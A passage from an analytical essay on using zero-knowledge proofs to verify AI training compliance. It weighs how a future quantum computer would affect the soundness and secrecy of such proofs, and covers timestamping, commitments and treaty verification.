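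| Li and Fan (SUMMER) | Recurrent networks | Probably kept, with about half the bits | No known attack with masks and long salts | Inferred from Merkle trees |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights, 131 seconds for one evaluation | Lost | Kept if the prover masks every message | Inferred from the discrete-log term in their theorem |

The systems of Tan and colleagues and *ZKBoost* also belong among the conditional cases.

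Sun and colleagues say that their system provably protects the data and the weights, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues also claim provable privacy. These claims don't determine the entries in the secrecy column, because a privacy proof may establish only computational zero-knowledge based on discrete logarithms, which a CRQC would break. A developer who wants to keep its weights secret for decades needs to find out whether the theorem establishes perfect, statistical or computational zero-knowledge, and whether the software uses the masks that the theorem assumes.

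### The distance to a frontier run

The 2027 example has a limit of 10^26 operations. By public estimates, the largest training runs had passed that by 2025, so the limit is low for frontier training.

Three of the published timings can be roughly compared by counting operations. If a network uses each weight once, training takes about six operations per weight for each example, two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. By this estimate, Sun and colleagues' update on 64 images takes about 4 billion operations, which they prove in under a second. Kaizen's network reuses its weights across the image, and one step takes about 15 billion operations, assuming images of 32 by 32 pixels. Liang and colleagues' largest evaluation takes about 13 trillion operations, all in the forward pass.

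| System | Operations proved per second | Time for 10^26 operations on 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 17 million | 1.9 million years |
| zkDL | 4 billion | 8,000 years |
| Liang and colleagues, 13 billion weights | 100 billion | 300 years |

The last row is too optimistic for training, because Liang and colleagues left out the backward pass and the optimizer. The table also assumes that speed stays the same for much larger models and that the machines divide the work perfectly.

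An A100 does roughly 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 100,000 of them would finish the run in about four months, so proving it at the fastest of these speeds takes about a thousand times as much computation as the training. Faster chips would speed up both, so researchers have to reduce the overhead to close the gap. Progress has been quick. In 2023, proving a model with 1,000 weights took minutes, and three years later proving one evaluation of a model with 13 billion weights took about two minutes.

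A regulator could reduce the work by checking only a sample of the training steps. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and the developer commits to the weights after each one. The regulator then asks for proofs of ten steps chosen at random. At 100 billion operations per second, the whole cluster would take about 28 hours to prove each step, or about 12 days for all ten. A developer who broke the rules in half of the steps would have about a 0.1% chance of going undetected, but one who used the banned dataset in only 100 steps would have a 99% chance.

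Sampling also relies heavily on the commitments, because a developer with a CRQC could reopen Pedersen commitments to suit whichever steps the regulator picked.

Even with enough computing power, a developer couldn't directly prove a training run it had already done. Sun et al. and Li and Fan both prove training in whole numbers modulo a prime, while real training uses floating-point numbers, which round differently. Small differences build up over many steps, so the proven run would end with different weights. The developer would have to train in the prover's arithmetic from the start, or prove that the rounding errors stayed within some limit at every step.

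### What a sound proof leaves out

If the proof system works perfectly and nobody has a CRQC, the regulator knows that the developer has data and weights that fit the statement. The developer could still break the rules in several ways.

The statement covers one pair of commitments, so a developer can train a second model without committing to it and use that model to help train the declared one. For example, it could secretly train a model with 10^27 operations, have that model write a large collection of text, and then train the declared model on that text with 8 · 10^25 operations. The proof for the declared model would be valid, but the regulator could not tell from it that the larger model exists.

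The starting weights create a similar problem. If they are part of the secret witness, the developer could start from a model it had already trained and prove only the last stage. The statement has to fix the starting weights, for example by deriving them from a public random seed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* fixes them with a public initialization, but a proof that starts from a public base model doesn't cover that model's training.

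A proof of training counts the operations in the declared program, which may be only a small part of what the developer's chips did. If the developer trained twenty versions and kept the best, it can prove the operation count of that version alone. A rule about hardware, such as a limit of 10,000 chips, is even harder to check. The developer could include a log of its chips in the witness and prove that the log lists 9,000. But the developer writes the log, so the proof shows only that a log listing 9,000 chips exists. Evidence of the actual number would have to come from the chips themselves, from inspections or from electricity records.

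A proof can show that no document in the dataset has a source label on a banned list, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. A developer who labels 300 papers on engineering viruses as "public web text" before committing to the dataset can still produce a valid proof, because the commitment only prevents the labels from being changed later.

Liang and colleagues' approach could help here because it tests the model without relying on labels. They mention a check in which the auditor chooses a text and the developer proves the model's loss on it. An unusually low loss is a common sign that the model memorized the text. A regulator could try this with passages from the banned papers, even if the developer had disguised them in its dataset. The result would be only a hint, because a model can predict a passage well when similar text is common, or predict a passage badly despite having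 trained on it. The regulator would also have to show the developer the passages, which is awkward if they describe how to make a virus more dangerous.

Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because it is built into the public checking algorithm. In Sun and colleagues' design, for example, the agency knows the architecture, the optimizer and the learning rates. Many developers regard these as trade secrets, but perfect zero-knowledge doesn't protect them because they are part of the statement being proved.

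A developer could move the training procedure into the witness, much as Google's team kept its circuit secret and published only the program that tested it. The public program would then run any training code and count its operations. This would probably make proving much slower, because specialized systems get much of their speed from being designed for a computation fixed in advance. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs.

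## Which property matters for proving compliance

Soundness protects the regulator against false claims, and zero-knowledge protects the developer against leaks. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) breaks the soundness of a correctly blinded Groth16 or PLONK proof but not its zero-knowledge. How much harm this does depends on when the developer made the proof, when someone relies on it, and whether anyone can tell how old it is.

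Suppose the developer trains its model in 2027 and sends the regulator a Groth16 proof. The regulator audits the developer in 2028, checks the proof and closes the case. The first CRQC starts running in 2032. In 2034 a former employee claims that the developer trained on the banned files, and a court has to decide how much weight to give the old proof.

### The same proof at different dates

The proof's value as evidence differs from case to case:

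1. The regulator checked the proof in 2028. Nobody could forge one at the time, so the regulator was right to accept it, and the CRQC doesn't change that.
2. The court runs the check in 2034 and knows from a reliable source that the file existed in 2028. Passing the check means little by itself in 2034, because a forgery would pass too. But nobody could have made a forgery in 2028, so the claim is credible.
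3. The court runs the check in 2034 and has only the developer's word for the file's age. The file could be a forgery from the week before, and no test on the file can settle it.
4. The developer makes the proof in 2033. The court has no reason to believe it, even if the developer is honest.

Thaler states the principle behind the second case in his a16z crypto article. Any proof generated before a CRQC existed is trustworthy, even if it uses elliptic curves, because attackers need a CRQC to find convincing proofs of false statements.

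*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports the Swiss cryptologist Andreas Renz's names for the other two problems. Forward forgery, as in the fourth case, means that an old verifier accepts new false proofs. Retroactive trust erosion, as in the third, means that old records lose their value as evidence because nobody can distinguish them from forgeries. Renz's analysis hasn't been peer reviewed, but the distinction is useful regardless of his other conclusions.

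A regulator can stop forward forgery by switching off the old verifier. It must do this for every developer, including those without a quantum computer, because one CRQC owner could sell the trapdoor to all of them.

Retroactive loss of trust in proofs mostly hurts honest developers. A developer that followed the rules in 2027 but has no trusted date for its proof can't use the proof to answer the employee's accusation in 2034. Soundness therefore protects the developer too, because the developer wants its proof to convince people.

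The regulator also needs a policy on old records. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* contrasts accepting a record because it was valid when the developer issued it with requiring it to pass the current verifier. Under the first policy, the regulator needs trusted issue dates. Under the second, every curve-based record lapses when the regulator changes its verifier, unless the developer proves the claim again. The regulator should choose before the change, because afterwards each side in a dispute will prefer the policy that helps it.

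### Dating a proof

If an official stored the proof in 2028 on a system that outsiders can't alter, the regulator knows how old the proof is. A court or a foreign government would have to take the regulator's word for its age, and so would a developer who feared that the regulator might lose the file.

Outsiders are usually convinced that a proof existed by a certain date through a timestamping service, which signs the file's hash together with the date. Most of these services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, both of which Shor's algorithm breaks. In 2034, someone with a large enough quantum computer could compute the service's private key from its public key, forge a proof and sign it with a date in 2028. The timestamp therefore becomes unreliable at the same time as the proof it is supposed to support.

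Publishing a hash avoids this problem. The regulator could put the proofs it received each month into a Merkle tree, print the 32-byte root in a newspaper and send it to archives in several countries. If the tree contained a million proofs, the developer could later use 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to show that its own was among them. To backdate a forgery, an attacker would have to find a file that fits a root already in print, which takes about 2^128 steps even with Grover's search. A Bitcoin block could also hold the root, since the order of Bitcoin's blocks depends on hashing.

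The regulator should include the statement in the dated file as well as the proof. Otherwise, someone with a CRQC could take an old proof with a genuine date and look for a different statement with the same number v. For example, the forged Groth16 proof with exponents 11, 13 and 92 passes for any statement whose v is 20. The developer also has to keep the exact file, because a re-randomized copy passes the verifier but has a different hash.

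If a service has already signed a timestamp with a key that a quantum computer could break, another service can sign it again with a post-quantum key. The second signature has to be made before the first CRQC exists, because a signature from 2033 only establishes that the file existed in 2033. According to Thaler, standardized hash-based signatures are 7 to 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature. The larger size matters for web browsers, which check several signatures for every connection, but not for a regulator with a few thousand files.

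### A quantum computer that nobody announces

Applying Thaler's principle requires knowing when the first CRQC started running, and its owner might keep it secret for years. Symbolic Software (2026) explains that Google's team has already withheld its attack circuits because publishing them would give a future attacker a blueprint. An intelligence agency would also have reason to keep the machine itself secret.

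The strength of a trusted date as evidence therefore varies. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer broke the rules. Honest developers always send a valid proof, and a dishonest developer can do so only if, on the proof's date, it had access to a CRQC or to a trapdoor computed by one. The table shows how the regulator should update its 20% estimate after receiving a valid proof.

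| Chance that a dishonest developer could forge on that date | Chance that this developer broke the rules |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

If the regulator puts the chance of secret access to a CRQC at 1% in 2028 and 50% in 2031, a proof from 2028 still removes nearly all of the regulator's suspicion, but a proof from 2031 removes less than half. The calculation assumes that dishonest developers are no more likely than others to have access to a CRQC, which is too generous to a state that built one partly to cheat.

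Experts disagree about how soon this could become a problem. Thaler, writing in late 2025, calls a CRQC in the 2020s highly unlikely and thinks even ten years would be ambitious. He defines a CRQC as a machine that can break a 256-bit curve or a 2,048-bit RSA key within about a month. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that a fault-tolerant machine might run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. He later clarified that factoring 15 would count, so his forecast is compatible with Thaler's. Gidney considers a CRQC within years possible but less likely than not. Ivezic considers one plausible within the working life of systems that people are building in 2026. Thaler regards the US target of 2035 as a reasonable deadline for replacing the old cryptography in government systems, not a prediction that a CRQC will exist by then.

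### An old commitment in a new proof

The court could order the developer to replace the old proof with a new one, made in 2034 using a STARK, about the weights and data behind the 2027 commitments. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes such audits, in which the developer computes whatever function of its dataset or model the auditor asks for and releases the answer with a proof.

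The STARK would be sound, but if the old commitments were Pedersen commitments, a developer with a CRQC could open them to a harmless model and dataset and produce a valid STARK about those. A trusted timestamp wouldn't prevent this, because the commitments really would date from 2027.

Designs in which the developer commits first and auditors ask questions later, such as ZkAudit, are the most exposed. The 2027 proof covered the files that were on the banned list that year, and a trusted date preserves that claim. If the employee accuses the developer of using a file that was never on the list, the old proof doesn't cover it, and the answer depends entirely on what the commitment contains in 2034.

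The developer can prevent this by replacing the commitment with a hash while the curve is still safe. In 2029, for example, it could make a Groth16 proof that the Pedersen commitment and a new salted SHA-256 hash commit to the same weights. The regulator checks and dates this linking proof, and later audits refer only to the hash. The linking proof needs to be sound only until the regulator has checked it.

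The hashing would take a lot of computation, but not an impossible amount. SHA-256 reads 64 bytes at a time, so a model with a billion 8-bit weights needs about 16 million applications. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* puts each application at roughly 25,000 constraints or more, which makes about 400 billion constraints in total. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025), proving a program with 23 million constraints took 33 minutes on one cloud machine. At that speed, the hashing alone would take one machine about a year, or 400 machines about a day. Proving that the Pedersen commitment opens to the same weights would add to this.

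### Making the proof again

The system Perry describes for a nuclear warhead treaty would be unusually easy to repair. Whenever a country moves, services or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other country a hash commitment to the new record and a Groth16 proof that the change follows the treaty. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter a warhead's history without being detected.

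The receiving country can delete each proof after checking it. It keeps only the 79-byte commitment and up to 140 bytes for the answer to a later challenge. For 10,000 records a day over 30 years, that comes to about 22 gigabytes. The country that owns the warheads keeps the original data, so it can regenerate any deleted proof.

Perry proposes this to save storage, but it would also allow recovery from a CRQC, since the owner could make the new proofs with a STARK over the same hashes. Thirty years of records would require about 110 million proofs, which would take one machine roughly 7,000 years at the speed of the Groth16 prototype. The countries would therefore have to choose to prove again only the records that matter in a dispute.

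An AI developer can do the same for a training run if it used salted hash commitments and kept the training data in the original order, the starting weights, the program, the random seeds and the salts. But it should destroy the random numbers that blinded the old proof, since a new proof doesn't need them.

Storing the records is cheap. A dense model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which take up roughly 70 terabytes at four bytes each. A hundred checkpoints of one terabyte each would let the developer prove different parts of the run in parallel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, so the drives for all of this would cost less than $8,000. Including the optimizer's internal state would make the checkpoints several times larger, but storage would still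 be cheap.

Proving the whole run again takes at least as much computation as proving it the first time, but a smaller proof is often enough. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update step from proofs that certify one property of the training. If the employee names a file, the developer can prove with a STARK that the committed dataset doesn't contain it. This takes one pass over the data. The evidence that this dataset produced these weights would still come from the 2027 proof, so that proof needs a trusted date.

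Repair also depends on the developer's circumstances. A bankrupt company can't prove anything, and one that deleted personal data at someone's request may no longer be able to reproduce the run. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping usage data for verification only briefly, perhaps for days, if no discrepancy appears. This would help secrecy but make it impossible to answer an accusation seven years later.

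| Failure | Repair once a CRQC exists |
|---|---|
| The verifier still accepts curve-based proofs | Switch it off and require STARKs |
| An old proof has no trusted date, but the commitments are hashes and the developer kept its records | Prove the claim again with a STARK |
| An old proof has no trusted date and the records are gone | No cryptographic repair |
| The commitment uses a curve and nobody linked it to a hash in time | None, unless the developer derived the blinding number from a hash of the contents |
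| An attacker has a badly blinded proof or a file encrypted with a curve | None |

### How long the secrets matter

The secrets in a training run lose their value at different speeds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run of 2034 would use about 16,000 times as much computation as the largest of 2027. Growth will probably slow, but even one doubling a year would make it 128 times as much. Few competitors in 2034 would therefore want the weights of a 2027 model for commercial reasons.

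Weights that could help someone build a weapon are different. They stay dangerous until defenses exist or equally capable models are public, even if newer models surpass them, so they have to stay secret at least that long. Baker and colleagues expect that nobody can restrict a given capability indefinitely, since chips and algorithms keep improving, and they see the purpose of verification as allowing time for defenses.

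Personal data stays sensitive the longest. If the training set contains a ten-year-old's medical record, the record could still embarrass or harm that person in the 2090s, far beyond Thaler's ten years. A developer should therefore assume that someone will eventually read any personal data it encrypts with elliptic-curve cryptography.

A developer's record of compliance has to stay convincing, rather than secret, for as long as someone could accuse the developer of breaking the rules.

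| Item | How long it matters | What has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial weights | Several years | Secrecy |
| Weights with dangerous capabilities | Until defenses or equivalent public models exist | Secrecy |
| Personal data | The lifetime of the people concerned | Secrecy |
| Compliance record | As long as disputes are possible, 30 years in Perry's example | Credibility |

### The argument for putting soundness first

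The regulator asks for a proof because it doesn't trust the developer. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a way to check training without trusting the trainer, assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls the training script, data, memory and storage. It also assumes that the trainer has limited computing power and can't break hashes, signatures or commitments. With a CRQC, the trainer could break the signatures and commitments that use elliptic curves and forge a proof of compliance.

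A forged proof can be worse than no proof. With no proof, a regulator that thinks there is a 20% chance a developer broke the rules might send inspectors or interview staff. If it receives a forged proof and believes forgery is impossible, it lowers that chance to zero and sends the inspectors elsewhere. Dishonest developers would also learn to rely on the weak check. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that violators will choose the part of a verification system where detection is least likely, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

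However, the regulator can stop accepting curve-based proofs as soon as it learns that someone can forge them. This limits the damage to the period between the first secret forgery and that discovery, and a regulator that switches to STARKs before the first forgery avoids the damage.

### The argument for putting secrecy first

*Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* points out that nobody can undo a leak, whereas a blockchain community can respond to forgery by freezing exposed accounts to stop an attacker from stealing more money.

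Secrecy also determines whether the regulator will have any proofs to check. Perry notes that arms control treaties have counted missiles and bombers because counting the warheads directly would reveal too much about them. The political scientist Jane Vaynman calls this the tradeoff between transparency and security. If a perfectly sound proof revealed the weights, AI developers and their governments would face a similar choice, and many would refuse to provide the proof.

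For this reason, Baker and colleagues would limit each test to a yes-or-no answer where possible. They point out that a model takes up terabytes, so an answer of a few kilobytes couldn't reveal it, but could still reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

The argument for putting secrecy first is weaker when the law can compel developers to take part. It also doesn't justify accepting an unsound proof, because the public gains nothing from protecting a developer's secrets if the developer is lying to the regulator. But only a leak is irreversible, so the developer has to secure secrecy before soundness.

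### A regulator and a treaty

Domestic regulators start with little assurance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari observes that the EU relies on developers' self-reported figures without an independent technical check, as the US did under its 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked). A proof that a CRQC might break in the 2030s would improve on self-reporting.

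The regulator can also use the law to make up for weaknesses in the proof. It can require developers to use hash commitments, keep their records and prove their claims again, and it can fine those who don't comply. It can also publish a date after which it won't accept curve-based proofs. The UK has set milestones for replacing quantum-vulnerable cryptography in 2028, 2031 and 2035, and the EU's roadmap sets targets of 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for medium-risk ones.

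A company is less likely than a state to have a secret CRQC, but the possibility isn't negligible. Google, for example, trains frontier models and employs the team that published the estimates for breaking Bitcoin's curve.

Both properties matter more under a treaty and are harder to guarantee. The party being checked is a state, which may have its own quantum program and an intelligence agency to hide it. The other side can't search its offices or fine it. A leak would benefit a rival government, which is better able than most companies to exploit stolen weights. Ansari finds that treaties need cryptographic proofs of training more than domestic regulators do, and that these proofs are among the least mature available methods.

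Recent treaty proposals therefore rely mainly on other methods. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving one step of a language model's output with zero-knowledge proofs took about 500,000 times as much computation as running the model, since the proof took 803 seconds per token on a chip that could otherwise produce 668 tokens a second. They rely more on secure chips, monitoring devices outside the chips, and people, including whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could inspect sensitive data and output only a harmless result, and estimates that this is one to four years away. It calls this zero-knowledge work, but secrecy would depend on trusting the AI system and its computer, with no simulator or mathematical guarantee.

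Some of these methods would also fail under a CRQC. Secure chips sign messages to show which program they ran, and an attacker who can compute the signing key can forge the messages. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small blocks on each chip work only with a valid license. The blocks check the license's elliptic-curve signatures using public keys that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. A state with a CRQC could compute the private keys and sign its own licenses, and nobody could change the public keys in chips already in use. Power meters, interviews and whistleblowers don't have this weakness.

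Records from monitoring devices could also help in a later dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that data centers routinely produce verifiable records of their activity, which could settle claims about particular incidents. In the 2034 case, such records might show whether the developer used its chips for an undeclared training run. These records need trusted dates, just as proofs do.

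The warhead system shows how a treaty can unintentionally favor one property over the other. The US and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, so Perry hashes every record with both an American and a Russian one and publishes both results. To change a record, a cheater would have to find two records that collide in both functions, but a flaw in either function could reveal a record's contents. All the salts also come from one long-term key. If that key leaked, the other country could test guesses against 30 years of records, and some entries, such as a warhead's location, have only a limited number of possible values.

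If a treaty adopted curve-based proofs, its members might also have to start replacing them before they had finished installing them. Ansari expects the methods that treaties need most to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so work that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Renz estimates that replacing a proof system takes three to five years.

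They would also have to agree on when to switch. A state that secretly had a CRQC would gain from every year of delay, and it could argue for delay by citing public evidence that no such machine exists.
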